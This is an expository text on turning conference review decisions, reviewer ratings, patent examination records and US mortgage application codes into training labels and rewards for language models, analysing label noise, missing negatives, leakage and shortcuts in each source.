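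Builders rarely know *c*, so they often estimate it by averaging the model's scores over papers known to be accepted. This works if those papers' acceptance could be predicted with certainty from their text, since each would then score exactly *c*. Conference decisions are much less predictable than that. If accepted papers had on average only a 56% chance of acceptance, this method would estimate *c* as 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45, and the corrected probability for the paper above would be 0.48 / 0.45 = 1.07, which is impossible. A safer way to estimate *c* is to take a list of papers known to be accepted and measure the share that the matching finds.

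The constancy assumption fails whenever the chance of being recorded depends on the kind of paper. Suppose theoretical papers rarely change titles and applied papers often do, so the matching finds 90% of accepted theoretical papers but only 60% of accepted applied ones. A theoretical paper and an applied paper that each have a true acceptance probability of 0.5 then score 0.45 and 0.30. Dividing both by an average *c* of 0.75 gives 0.60 and 0.40. The error now affects the ranking, and a reward model built on these scores would reward a writer for choosing theory.

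Konan and colleagues' results show that implied rejections are a poor substitute for real ones. A model trained on their 83,656 arXiv papers was right 77.5% of the time on held-out arXiv papers, but only 60.7% of the time on ICLR's actual decisions. A model trained on about 25,000 ICLR papers was right on 68.3% of the ICLR decisions. The arXiv score may be higher partly because the task is easier, since authors often upload the accepted version of a paper after revising it for reviewers.

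### How far a paper determines its verdict

The organisers of NeurIPS measured the noise in their own decisions in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two independent committees. According to Konan and colleagues' summary, about 26% of papers were accepted, the committees disagreed on about 23%, and each committee would have rejected roughly half the papers the other accepted. Two committees accepting 26% of papers at random would have disagreed on 38%.

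These figures allow an estimate of the best accuracy that any model could reach. Let *p* be a paper's chance of acceptance by a randomly drawn committee. The two committees disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so

- average of p = 0.26
- average of 2p(1 − p) = 0.23, which makes the average of p² equal to 0.145

An accepted paper would therefore succeed again with probability 0.145 / 0.26, or 56%. Konan and colleagues fitted a distribution to these averages and calculated that a predictor knowing every paper's *p* would be right 83.3% of the time, only nine points better than always predicting rejection. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the ceiling is 80.2%. They treat the ceiling as a rough guide because it depends on one historical experiment.

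No real reader knows *p*, so a second committee is a more realistic comparison. The same averages imply that its verdicts would match the first committee's about 70% of the time on a balanced test.

Decisions at ICLR may now be noisier than that. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) estimates that two readings of the same paper for ICLR 2027 correlate at only 0.19. In a simulated conference of 40,458 papers with that level of noise, new reviewers accepted only 47% of the papers that had been accepted the first time. The paper defines quality as what reviewers' judgments have in common, and by that measure 22% of the accepted papers came from the bottom half of the pool. With this much noise, a second committee would match the first on only about 61% of papers in a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections.

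By this standard, the 68.3% accuracy that Konan and colleagues achieved on a balanced set of ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026 is a good result. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to output "Accept" or "Reject" from images of a paper's pages, and it had an AUC of 0.736. The best untuned frontier model reached 65.6% accuracy, and a simple statistical model using features such as length and the number of figure references reached 61.1%. The trained model did well on papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low, but was close to chance on those in the middle. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, 82% of the rejections it predicted and 47% of the acceptances were correct.

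The same labels worked badly as a reward. Konan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version that reasoned in writing before giving its decision. It received a reward of 0.8 for the right decision and 0.2 for the right format. Its AUC was 0.517, barely above chance. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning long arguments from one noisy bit per paper. Untrained models of this type predicted acceptance for nearly every paper. This may have made the problem worse, because the training compares answers within a group and learns nothing when they are all the same.

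Prompting a strong model can produce a useful score without training on decisions. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a commercial system that he founded and operates, on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. He fixed the hypotheses in advance and used models whose training data ended before the conference released its decisions. The system's score separated rejected from accepted papers with an AUC of 0.82, and reviewers had rejected 90% of the papers in its lowest-scoring fifth. With a stronger model on 100 of the papers, the full system reached an AUC of 0.87 and a one-paragraph prompt reached 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

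A third of the accepted papers in Georgantas's sample were orals, the small group that the conference selects for talks. Orals are easier to tell from rejections than ordinary acceptances are, so the result doesn't mean that prompting beats Konan and colleagues' training. On Konan and colleagues' ICLR test, which didn't overrepresent orals, prompted frontier models had AUCs of about 0.63 to 0.71.

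Better prompts mostly change how severely a model rates papers. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) tested ten prompting conditions on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. Guidance written for area chairs cut the average gap between one model's ratings and the human ratings from 1.46 points to 0.20. But a reward that compares papers depends on their order, and the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

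### Rewards from reviewers' ratings

An average rating carries more information than a yes or no, since it also distinguishes a narrow rejection from a clear one. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model that reads a paper along with related work and writes a review ending in a rating. Half of the reward comes from rules, which penalise missing sections and pay for a rating close to the human average:

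closeness = exp( −(human average − model's rating)² / 2σ² )

The constant σ sets how fast the reward falls. With σ = 1, an error of one point gives a reward of 0.61 and an error of three points gives 0.01. The other half of the reward comes from a judge model, which compares the new review with a reference review and outputs 1 if it rates the new one higher.

The training set for this stage had 17,877 papers, including 13,312 from ICLR and 3,994 from NeurIPS. NeurIPS releases few rejections, so its papers in the set are probably mostly acceptances. Zeng and colleagues tested the model on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. Its rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.335 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.634 after reinforcement learning. But they chose the test papers so that ratings were spread evenly over the scale, which makes the papers easier to rank than those from a normal year,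 when many ratings fall near the middle.

That bunching also caused a problem in training. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, the model rated almost every paper near 6. Because so many human averages lie between 5 and 6, a model can earn a steady reward without distinguishing between papers, much as partial credit for neighbouring tiers favoured middling answers about journals. Zeng and colleagues countered this by using fewer papers with middling ratings and repeating those with extreme ones, but they also needed the supervised stage.

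Without the judge model in the reward, the written reviews were no better overall than before reinforcement learning. Training on the conference record taught the model to choose a number, but the improvement in its prose depended on the preferences of the judge, another language model.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, concentrated on how the model investigates a paper. Their system reads one section at a time and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes, and every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in that log. The reward adds up four components: a penalty for invalid actions, a score for completeness, a judge model's marks for technical depth and grounding in the paper, and agreement with the human average:

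score agreement = 1 − |model's rating − human average| / 9

The researchers trained and validated their system on 4,011 papers from ICLR 2025 and tested it on 1,000 from ICLR 2026. Its average across four measures of review quality and score agreement was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for their own reimplementation of ReviewRL. Experienced reviewers who compared reviews of 50 papers preferred the system's reviews to every alternative on three of four quality measures.

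Little of this advantage came from the conference's verdicts. The two systems had almost the same score agreement, 0.88 and 0.89. A score of 0.88 corresponds to an average error of about 1.1 points, and a program that gave every paper the same middling rating might do nearly as well. A harder test used 115 papers, each with one deliberately inserted logical error, from a dataset Gurevych had built earlier with Nils Dycke. ProReviewer mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and the best alternative did so in 21%. A model can evidently learn to give plausible ratings while missing most of the faults that should determine them.

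Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, left both decisions and ratings out of the reward. Nine automatic scores measure how far a review covers matters such as criticism, methods, praise and suggestions, and whether its wording relates to the manuscript. Two more measure whether its remarks about figures and novelty agree with assessments from other models, and a last component rewards the required format. Human reviews still affect the reward indirectly, because the programs that check agreement were trained on sentences from them.

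The dataset had 234 papers, 130 from computer science, 80 from biology and 24 from the physical sciences. The system had the highest overall quality of the seven compared, several of which used a much larger commercial model. But overall quality was the sum of the nine scores that training rewarded, so the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The score for criticism fell during training, while the score for praise and several others rose. The paper also says that each agreement reward improved its own target, but its figures for novelty don't support this, since agreement was 0.56 with both rewards and 0.58 with neither.

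### Citations in place of the verdict

A model that imitates reviewers will also imitate their mistakes. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, therefore replaced the verdict with later citations. They first fine-tuned a model on 16,861 papers with reviews and ratings, and then applied reinforcement learning to 5,567 accepted papers. The reward compares the model's rating *r* with a target that depends on the citation count *c* (here a number of citations, not a probability):

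target = min(10, c / 5)

reward = 10 − 1.8 · |r − target| + 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7

A paper with 25 citations has a target of 5, and any paper with 50 or more has a target of 10. Because of the bonus, the reward for a paper with 200 citations jumps from 4.4 at a rating of 6.9 to 8.6 at a rating of 7.

The test used 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with later citations. On the 1,000 most cited of these papers, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.681 before reinforcement learning and 0.492 for the original reviewers. Using only those 1,000 makes the model look better, because nobody could have selected them at the time of review. The reviewers were also answering a different question. Simple predictors that used no language model reached 0.53 on the same papers.

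The model may also have read about some of these papers during its original training. On 218 papers that became public after that training ended, its correlation was 0.651, compared with 0.392 for the reviewers, so memory doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the model gave few papers ratings high enough to save them from rejection. Of the 211 papers with at least 29 citations, it gave 9.5% a rating of 7 or more, compared with 1.4% for the reviewers.

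The citation test is also missing negatives, because it includes fewer than a quarter of the 10,253 rejected papers in the full dataset. The rest either never appeared elsewhere or changed too much for the matching to find them. The results therefore concern rejected papers that another venue published, and are weak evidence of how the model would rate the others. Raw citation counts also favour popular subfields. When Rasool and colleagues measured success relative to papers from the same field and year, adjusting the reward in the same way raised the correlation from 0.623 to 0.641.

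### Reviews written with AI

All these methods assume that the records contain human judgment, which is becoming less true. Georgantas cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-generated text, that AI wrote about 21% of the official ICLR 2026 reviews in full. If those reviews were spread randomly across submissions, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of receiving at least one. Konan and colleagues cite earlier research that found substantial AI editing in up to 17% of reviews, and a randomised trial in which AI feedback led 27% of the reviewers who received it to revise their reviews.

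Review scores largely determine the decision, so AI-written reviews affect the acceptance labels as well as the review text. A model trained on these decisions learns partly from other language models' reviews, including any weakness those models share, such as a bias toward fluent prose. Testing a prompted model against the conference's decisions also becomes less informative, since some of the agreement may arise because a similar model had already reviewed the paper.

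So far, the labels don't seem to have become easier for models to predict. Accuracy fell sharply between 2025 and 2026 for both Konan and colleagues' system and the frontier models. But ICLR also shortened its rebuttals in 2026, and the gap in ratings between accepted and rejected papers was the narrowest Konan and colleagues had seen, so the fall can't be attributed to AI reviews alone.

Training only on decisions from before 2023, when few reviewers had access to capable language models, would avoid most of the contamination, but standards and topics in machine learning change quickly. Konan and colleagues found that even a model trained on decisions up to 2025 did poorly on papers from 2026, and they added the newer records, including AI-written reviews, to their training set.

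## Patent grants and labels that record a procedural stage

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes most applications about 18 months after filing, whether or not they later succeed. Its archive therefore includes failed applications, whereas most conferences keep rejected papers private. It also has a dated code for each step of every case. But it has no final status for "refused on the merits". An application that doesn't become a patent ends as "abandoned", which doesn't show why the procedure stopped.

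### From filing to a final status

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The *claims*, a list of numbered sentences in the application, define what the patent covers. An examiner compares them with *prior art* (earlier patents and publications) and applies four legal tests. The claimed invention must be of a kind that patent law protects, new, and not obvious, and the application must describe it clearly and fully. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny et al., 2026) identifies obviousness as the test that leaves examiners the most discretion, because they must judge whether it would have been obvious to combine several earlier documents.

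The examiner's written decisions are called *office actions*. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025) describes the usual cycle. If the examiner finds a ground for rejection, the first office action is a "non-final rejection" that cites the closest prior art. The applicant argues against the rejection or amends the claims, and the examiner compares the claims with the prior art again. If the objections remain, the examiner normally issues a "final rejection".

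Even then the applicant can pay for continued examination, which starts another round, or appeal the rejection to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of administrative judges. If the examiner is satisfied, the office sends a notice of allowance and issues the patent once the applicant pays a fee. The office records the application as abandoned if the applicant misses a deadline, stops paying, or loses an appeal and takes it no further.

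Applicants often overcome final rejections. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects the full correspondence behind 480 recent US patents, including 152 final rejections. The office later granted a patent in every one of these cases, so a dataset builder who labeled the applications 0 at final rejection would have mislabeled them all.

### An allowed application that ends as abandoned

Suppose a small company applies for a patent on a bicycle helmet that calls for help after a crash. Spangher and colleagues use the codes below to build labels from the patent office's event log.

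| Date | Event | Code |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | The company claims any helmet with a crash sensor and a transmitter | |
| September 2013 | The office publishes the application | |
| January 2014 | Non-final rejection: an earlier patent describes such a helmet | CTNF |
| April 2014 | The company limits the claim to sensors that measure rotation | |
| August 2014 | Final rejection: two earlier documents make this obvious | CTFR |
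| October 2014 | The examiner replies that a proposed change would not help | CTAV |
| November 2014 | The company pays for continued examination and adds that the helmet calls only if the rider lies still for 30 seconds | |
| March 2015 | Notice of allowance | N/=. |
| July 2015 | The company has left the helmet business and has not paid the fee, so the office records an abandonment | begins with ABN |

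The examiner approved this invention, but the application gets a 0, just like one whose owner gave up because the idea was old.

Spangher and colleagues found this error in their data. Their main patent task contains 579,084 applications, half granted and half abandoned, and about 3.3% of the abandoned ones had first received a notice of allowance. Roughly 9,500 applications that an examiner had been ready to approve are therefore labeled 0.

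This error alone has little effect, since a model that ranked every approved application above every refused one would still reach an AUC of about 0.98 on these labels. But the 3.3% is a minimum, because the codes can't identify the other applications that failed for reasons unrelated to merit. If an applicant never answered the first rejection, the log doesn't show whether they accepted the examiner's objection, ran out of money or dropped the product.

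The same log is also unreliable for counting how many rounds an application went through. Spangher and colleagues originally counted every CTAV as an office action, although a CTAV is only a short reply to a proposal made after a final rejection. They also counted CTEQs ("Quayle" actions), in which the examiner considers the claims allowable and asks only for formal corrections. For later work, they counted only non-final and final rejections and removed duplicate entries.

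A builder can sometimes avoid false refusals by choosing codes more carefully. For a separate archive of registrations, Spangher and colleagues took their negatives from one abandonment code and excluded a similar-looking one whose cases had already passed examination. This keeps those approved cases out of the negatives, but the reasons the other applicants gave up remain unknown.

### Pending, revived and recent applications

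An applicant can sometimes revive an abandoned application. Spangher and colleagues' rule checks for an abandonment code anywhere in a case's history, so a revived application that is still under examination can get a 0.

Pending cases distort the success rate even when a builder leaves them out. Suppose 100 companies file in the same year, and 60 will eventually get a patent. Three years later, the office has granted 20 patents, 25 applicants have given up and 55 cases are pending. The success rate among decided cases is 20 out of 45, or 44%, compared with a final rate of 60%. Failures can enter the record sooner because an applicant can give up by leaving one letter unanswered, while a contested grant takes at least one more round. If the builder counts pending cases as failures, the apparent rate falls to 20%.

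In Spangher and colleagues' data, grants made up only 32% to 44% of the labelled applications from 2022 to 2024, compared with a baseline of 50%, so they kept only applications published by the end of 2021. The share of grants still rose from 46% for 2011 to 59% for 2017. A random split between training and test data lets a model exploit this change by recognising the period from the vocabulary. The random split raised AUCs by about 0.03 compared with training on applications up to 2016 and testing on later ones.

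Near-copies can inflate scores too. Applicants often file follow-up applications that repeat most of an earlier text. The dataset doesn't group these related applications, so a model can train on one and be tested on another. The dataset also had 3,427 exact duplicates, 533 of them with conflicting labels.

### The granted claims are not the filed claims

If the helmet company had paid the fee, its application would have been labeled 1. But a builder who used the published text, as Spangher and colleagues did, would have attached that label to a rejected claim that covered any helmet with a crash sensor. The label would mean only that some version of the claims eventually succeeded.

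Amendments usually make the main claim longer, because they add conditions that narrow what it covers. In Ikoma and Mitamura's sample of computing patents, the first claim rejected for lack of novelty averaged 112 words, while the amended claim that the office accepted averaged 216. *InstructPatentGPT* (Lee, 2024) compared first claims in eight areas of artificial intelligence and found that the granted versions were 53% to 74% longer than those in the published applications.

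If a builder tries to fix the mismatch by labelling the granted wording 1 and the filed wording 0, a model can tell the versions apart without knowing anything about the prior art. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) found that granted claims at the European Patent Office contained an average of 12.1 reference numerals, such as the "(10)" in "a device (10)", compared with 0.3 in the claims as filed.

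Granted wording is more useful as something to imitate. In *Enriching Patent Claim Generation with European Patent Dataset*, Jiang, Li and Goetz (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a small model to write claims from an invention's description, one on 6,972 granted European patents and the other on the same number of pre-grant US applications. A judge model preferred the European-trained copy on every quality it scored, even when the test patents were American, although the US-trained copy matched the wording of the American claims more closely. Because the European texts were final versions and also came from a different drafting tradition, the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

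### Predicting the outcome from the examiner

Knowing who examined an application is more informative than a simple reading of its text. Spangher and colleagues measured each examiner's *leniency*, meaning how often that examiner grants patents, and left out the case they wanted to predict:

leniency for case i = (S − yᵢ) / (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of applications the examiner has decided, *S* is how many of them became patents, and *yᵢ* is 1 if case *i* did and 0 otherwise. Suppose an examiner decided five applications and granted three. The leniency is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.50 for a granted case and (3 − 0) / 4 = 0.75 for an abandoned one. Subtracting *yᵢ* keeps a case's own outcome from helping to predict itself. The formula slightly overcorrects, since abandoned cases get a higher score than granted ones, but the gap is only 1 / (n − 1), which is negligible at a realistic caseload.

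Examiner leniency alone predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.681. Models that used word frequencies in the claims and abstract reached 0.654 to 0.658. Leniency would give about the same AUC if half the examiners granted 68% of their applications in this balanced dataset and the other half granted 32%.

Some of that difference comes from the technology rather than the examiner. The grant rate of the examiner's *art unit*, the team that handles a given technical area, had an AUC of 0.607 by itself, and 0.633 when calculated separately for each year. Spangher and colleagues also caution that the leniency score comes partly from the outcomes being predicted. It includes decisions the examiner made after this one, and probably some on near-copies of the same application, so nobody could have calculated it at filing.

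The word-frequency models are also weak baselines. A fine-tuned language model had earlier appeared to reach about 0.70, but Spangher and colleagues withdrew the comparison. That model had apparently been trained on a different file, in which technology, period and length all helped to predict the outcome. Its input was also limited to the first 1,024 tokens, and 44% of the applications were longer. It is still unclear how well a strong model would predict grants from the text under fair conditions.

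Predicting a different outcome didn't help. Spangher and colleagues trained the same kind of word-frequency model on applications up to 2016 to predict six different events, and tested it on later applications.

| Outcome predicted from the text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Grant or abandonment | 0.653 |
| Allowance in the first office action | 0.636 |
| Appeal after a final rejection | 0.606 |
| Abandonment after two rounds | 0.605 |
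| At least two rejections | 0.577 |
| Continued examination after a final rejection | 0.565 |

They take this as a sign that all of these labels mainly reflect differences between examiners. The applicant's budget may also matter, particularly for appeals and continued examination, which the applicant chooses and pays for.

The text of an application reveals its technology, which determines the art unit that examines it. A model trained on grant decisions can therefore earn reward by favouring subjects whose examiners are lenient.

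A builder could reduce this effect by subtracting the examiner's approval rate from each label. A grant from someone who approves 80% of applications would then count as +0.2, and a grant from someone who approves 30% as +0.7. But if the stricter examiner approves fewer applications because they receive weaker ones, the correction scores those applications too high.

### Whether applicants draw their examiner at random

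Jang and colleagues describe the assignment of applications to examiners as effectively random within technology areas, and summarise a substantial economics literature on its effects. Lemley and Sampat reported in 2012 that grant rates vary widely between examiners, and that experienced examiners grant more often and cite less prior art. Frakes and Wasserman found in 2017 that promotion gives examiners less time for each case and raises their grant rate, and that the additional patents are of below-average quality. Other economists have linked examiners' habits to how much a patent covers and how often its owner ends up in court.

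Righi and Simcoe showed in 2019 that more specialised examiners have lower grant rates, which complicates the picture of examiner assignment as a lottery. If examiners specialise, some see more of certain inventions than their colleagues do, and assignment is at best random among applications on similar subjects. A researcher can test whether assignment is random within an art unit and year by checking whether facts fixed at filing, such as the number of claims or the size of the company, predict the leniency of the examiner who gets the case. If assignment is random, these facts should not predict leniency. Economists who use differences between decision-makers to correct for selection, as in lending, depend on the same condition.

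Even with random assignment, each application gets only one examiner, and nobody sees what the others would have decided. Jang and colleagues tried to supply these missing decisions with simulated examiners. They took 100 applications that had gone to appeal and had 14 versions of a language-model examiner assess each one. The versions differed in five numerical settings: strictness, how broadly to read the claims, how much evidence to require before combining documents, seniority and specialisation.

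With every setting in the middle, the simulated examiners granted the patent or asked for amendments in 41.6% of cases. Raising strictness alone reduced that share to 8.0%, while no other single setting changed it by more than 6.4 percentage points. A version with several lenient settings reached 99.5%. The examiners disagreed most about obviousness, at 71% of the possible maximum, compared with 37% for clarity and description.

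Jang and colleagues instructed the strict simulated examiners to resolve doubts in favour of rejection, so, as they acknowledge, the direction of the main result was built in. The size of the effect shows how strongly one language model reacts to a number in its prompt, and the effect may be quite different for real examiners. The seniority result is more interesting because the simulated senior examiners granted more often, as real ones do, even though the prompt gave no direction. But the model may have learned that pattern from published research.

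The Board's decision matched at least one simulated examiner in 99 of the 100 cases. Because one version almost always approves and two rarely do, this would happen with nearly any set of cases. A better test is whether the group favours the applications that the Board favoured. When the Board upheld the rejection, 61.3% of the simulated examiners agreed with the Board, but when it overturned the rejection, only 43.4% did. The average of the two is 52%, and random guessing would give 50%.

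Decisions from a realistic range of examiners would make a better label than a single decision, because they would separate an application that nearly every examiner would grant from one granted by luck. These simulations don't yet provide that range. In them, the question of whether an invention is the kind of thing patent law protects also came up in only one of the 29 cases where it was part of the Board's decision.

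### Promotional language and the grant decision

Some features of a patent application's wording are associated with its outcome even after controlling for the examiner and the technology. In *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026) counted how often 135 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", appeared in 2,748,927 US applications filed between 2010 and 2023. They sorted the applications into five equal groups by this frequency and matched otherwise similar applications across groups. Compared with applications in the group with the most promotional words, those in the group with the fewest were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be granted, 5.9 points more likely to change owners and 5.3 points more likely to win an appeal.

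The pattern held in seven of eight technical fields and reversed slightly in the eighth, electricity. The least experienced fifth of examiners were much less likely to grant applications with promotional wording, while the most experienced fifth were slightly more likely to. Research funding seems to show the opposite pattern. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite linked promotional words to up to twice the chance of success. A reward model trained on one institution's decisions could therefore teach a style that another institution penalizes.

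Zhao and colleagues argue that examiners may be screening out the most promising inventions, because promotional wording was also associated with greater novelty and more citations. The evidence for this is thin. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words was associated with a rise of only 0.37 points on a 100-point novelty ranking. The citation figures cover only granted patents. If examiners hold promotional applications to a higher standard, the ones they grant will be better on average, even if promotional applications as a whole are no better than the rest.

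The list of words is also broader than the examples suggest, and includes "accurate", "efficient", "robust" and "relevant", which engineers use in ordinary technical description. Some of the measured penalty may therefore be due to the kinds of invention that need such words in their descriptions.

The grant outcome also records a procedural stage, since Zhao and colleagues gave granted applications a 1 and all others a 0. Their data dates from March 2024 and includes filings up to 2023. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 applicants waited 20.5 months on average for a first office action, so many of the later filings can't have had a decision yet. The analysis controls for filing year, which removes the overall drop in grants among recent filings, but it wouldn't remove a difference in how quickly promotional and plain applications from the same year and field are decided.

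### The examiner's reasons as labels

Office actions contain much more detail than a grant or an abandonment. They identify which claims fail, on which legal ground, and because of which passage in an earlier document. A training set built from them could reward a model for finding the right objection, whatever happened to the application afterwards.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models could write the next office action in their 480 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at choosing the right type of decision, with 52.8% accuracy, but always answering "allowance" would have been right for 44.6% of the office actions. The models tended to invent conflicts with prior art and reject applications that the examiner had allowed. Giving them the documents that the examiner had considered didn't reliably help, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.4%. The models tested were well behind the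 best ones of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what models can now do.

Part of this score again measures procedure, because whether a rejection is final depends largely on the round it comes in. For one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, 37% of errors came from labeling a non-final rejection as final. The dataset also contains only applications that eventually succeeded, so all its rejections concern inventions that the office found patentable in some form.

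#### Why an unrejected claim may not be new

Spangher and colleagues built a more detailed task from 56,111 individual claims. They labeled a claim positive if the examiner had rejected it and negative otherwise. A model received each claim with eight earlier documents and had to determine whether they disclosed its content. For rejected claims, one of the eight was the document the examiner had cited, and the other seven were fillers from the same technical class. The other claims had no cited document, so all eight were fillers.

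The cited document was present for 99.66% of the positives and none of the negatives, so its presence alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.998. It was also in the last position 86.6% of the time. Spangher and colleagues concluded that the data can't be used to test whether a model finds the right document unless someone reshuffles the documents and removes the examiner's citation.

A more serious problem was that the negatives, claims with no recorded rejection, were not necessarily new. An examiner may leave a claim unrejected because it is new, but also because they never reached it or didn't search for it. Examiners rejected some claims in later office actions that the sample didn't include, and the extraction program missed some rejections. In one suspicious group of negatives, about 76% were actually rejected claims.

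The positives were also mixed, because they included claims that the examiner had rejected for unclear wording or other reasons unrelated to earlier documents. In about 44% of the positives, none of the eight documents disclosed the claim. A model trained on the text still gave those claims an average rejection probability of about 0.72, which suggests that it had learned features common to claims that draw objections.

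An automatic novelty check built from this material barely improved predictions of whether the office would grant an application. It accounted for 2.5% of the uncertainty, or 3.9% when given the examiner's own citations. The check was weak because its search step found only about a fifth of the documents that examiners had cited. But supplying those citations helped only a little, which suggests that better searching alone wouldn't have made the grant label much easier to predict.

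#### Labels for each part of a claim

Knappich and colleagues worked with the individual features of a claim. For example, a method for sorting documents might have three features: converting text into tokens, passing them through a neural network, and mapping the result to a category. A claim is new over an earlier document if that document fails to disclose at least one of the claim's features. European examiners often write out this comparison, citing the passage that discloses each feature.

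The dataset has 3,658 first claims from computing and communications. Half are originals that an examiner rejected, labeled as not new, and half are versions that the office granted, labeled as new. Knappich and colleagues matched the two groups by length and removed the reference numerals. A small classifier given only the claim, without the earlier document, still got 75.2% right. It appears to have relied on phrases such as "characterized in that", which drafters use to narrow a claim.

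The best language model, which read both texts and had no training on the labels, scored 70.7%, which is lower than the classifier's score but more informative. It still scored 67.5% on 278 claims chosen because the classifier had got them wrong. Training a model with these labels as a reward would probably have favoured the classifier's shortcut, which was easier and more accurate.

Ikoma and Mitamura's results show the same danger. With a few worked examples and a written explanation, GPT-4o classified 72.9% of claims correctly from the claim alone and 53.8% when the cited passages were included. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced claim length in the training data but not in the test data, so length could still have helped in the test.

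Rewarding the individual features and passages makes this shortcut less useful, because a model has to say where the earlier document discloses each feature. Knappich and colleagues' best system scored 20.9 out of 100 on a combined measure of whether it found the cited passages and avoided others. Some passages counted as errors may be correct, since examiners cite only enough passages to make their case. The dataset uses the words that applicants added before grant to identify the new features. This is a reasonable guess, but applicants also add words for clarity.

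### Reinforcement learning on examination records

No published system appears to use reinforcement learning on examiners' actual refusals. Lee's *InstructPatentGPT* comes closest. Lee trained a reward model to distinguish the first claims of granted patents from those of published applications, then used reinforcement learning to make a six-billion-parameter model, already trained on patent text, write claims that scored higher.

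In that experiment, Lee linked granted patents to their own earlier publications, so most of the negatives seem to be first drafts of claims that later succeeded, and none are refusals. A claim that the examiner allowed without changes would appear with both labels. Lee considered using a USPTO dataset of 4.4 million office actions, but its coverage didn't match the patents in the study and it lacked the text of the rejected claims.

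The granted versions were at least 53% longer, so a reward model could do well by measuring length, and the writing model could then raise its reward by adding conditions. Lee notes that longer claims may be easier to get granted but may make the patent less valuable. A claim narrowed by many conditions might be new but have no commercial value. Lee also ran separate experiments that rewarded length directly. Lee presents the work as a proof of concept and says the quality of the generated text needs improvement.

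Other systems take their rewards from different parts of the patent record. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to reward a model for assigning a patent to the correct technical category, with more weight on the finer levels of the classification. The record gives a definite category for each patent, but that category does not depend on whether the invention deserves a patent.

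Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, used 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office. Each report lists the queries that a professional searcher ran and the earlier documents that the searcher cited. A model writes a series of queries, a search engine runs them, and the training procedure gives credit to a query that keeps a cited document while returning fewer results. The value of a result set containing *h* documents is

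s(h) = 1 / (1 + (h / 100)²)

A set of 1,000 documents has a value of 0.01, and a set of 50 has a value of 0.80. If a cited document first appears among 1,000 results and a later query finds it among 50, the later query receives a reward of 0.79 divided by the number of cited documents in the case. The first discovery receives no reward, so the model can start with broad queries without penalty. The method trains on batches of recorded attempts and gives more weight to the queries that received credit, so it is closely related to reinforcement learning.

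After five rounds of training, the median size of the smallest set containing a cited document fell from 768 to about 49. The model placed 55% of the cited documents in sets of fewer than 100, compared with 28% for the professional searchers. But it found only 88% of them overall, while the professionals' queries found 97%. A version that scored whole search strategies instead of single queries found 99%, with a median set of about 130.

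These labels avoid two of the problems with grant decisions. A computer can check whether a query returned a cited document, and the scoring never treats an uncited document as irrelevant. But finding the documents is only the first part of an examiner's work, and the reward does not measure whether those documents defeat the claim.

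## Loan approvals and outcomes seen only for approved applicants

A lending archive offers two possible training targets: whether the lender approved an application, and whether the borrower repaid. Training on approvals teaches a model to imitate past lenders, including their errors and prejudices. Repayment is closer to what matters because it shows how the lender's decision turned out, but it exists only for approved loans.

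### What the US mortgage file records

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires many US lenders to report their mortgage applications. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of about 10 million reported applications for 2023. The lender gives each entry an action code. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which publishes the data, defines these codes in its reporting rules.

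| Code | Action | Label for the lender's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan originated | Positive |
| 2 | Approved but not accepted | Positive |
| 3 | Denied | Negative, with exceptions |
| 4 | Withdrawn by applicant | None |
| 5 | File closed for incompleteness | None |
| 6 | Purchased loan | None |
| 7 | Preapproval request denied | Negative, for preapprovals only |
| 8 | Preapproval approved but not accepted | Positive, for preapprovals only |

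Counting only originated loans as positives would label approved applicants who took a better offer elsewhere as failures. The lender made no decision on withdrawn or incomplete applications, so they belong in neither class. A purchased loan usually reflects another lender's decision, and that lender may have already reported the same loan under code 1 (loan originated). Preapproval requests need separate treatment because those that applicants withdrew or left incomplete never enter the file, and those that lead to a loan are recorded under code 1.

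Code 3 also covers some cases that few people would call refusals. Suppose an applicant asks for $300,000 and the lender offers $270,000. If the applicant takes the smaller loan, the lender reports an origination. If the applicant declines, the lender must report a denial of the original request. The lender's judgment is the same in both cases, so the label depends on the applicant's reply. The public file has no code for counteroffers, so a builder can't find and remove these cases.

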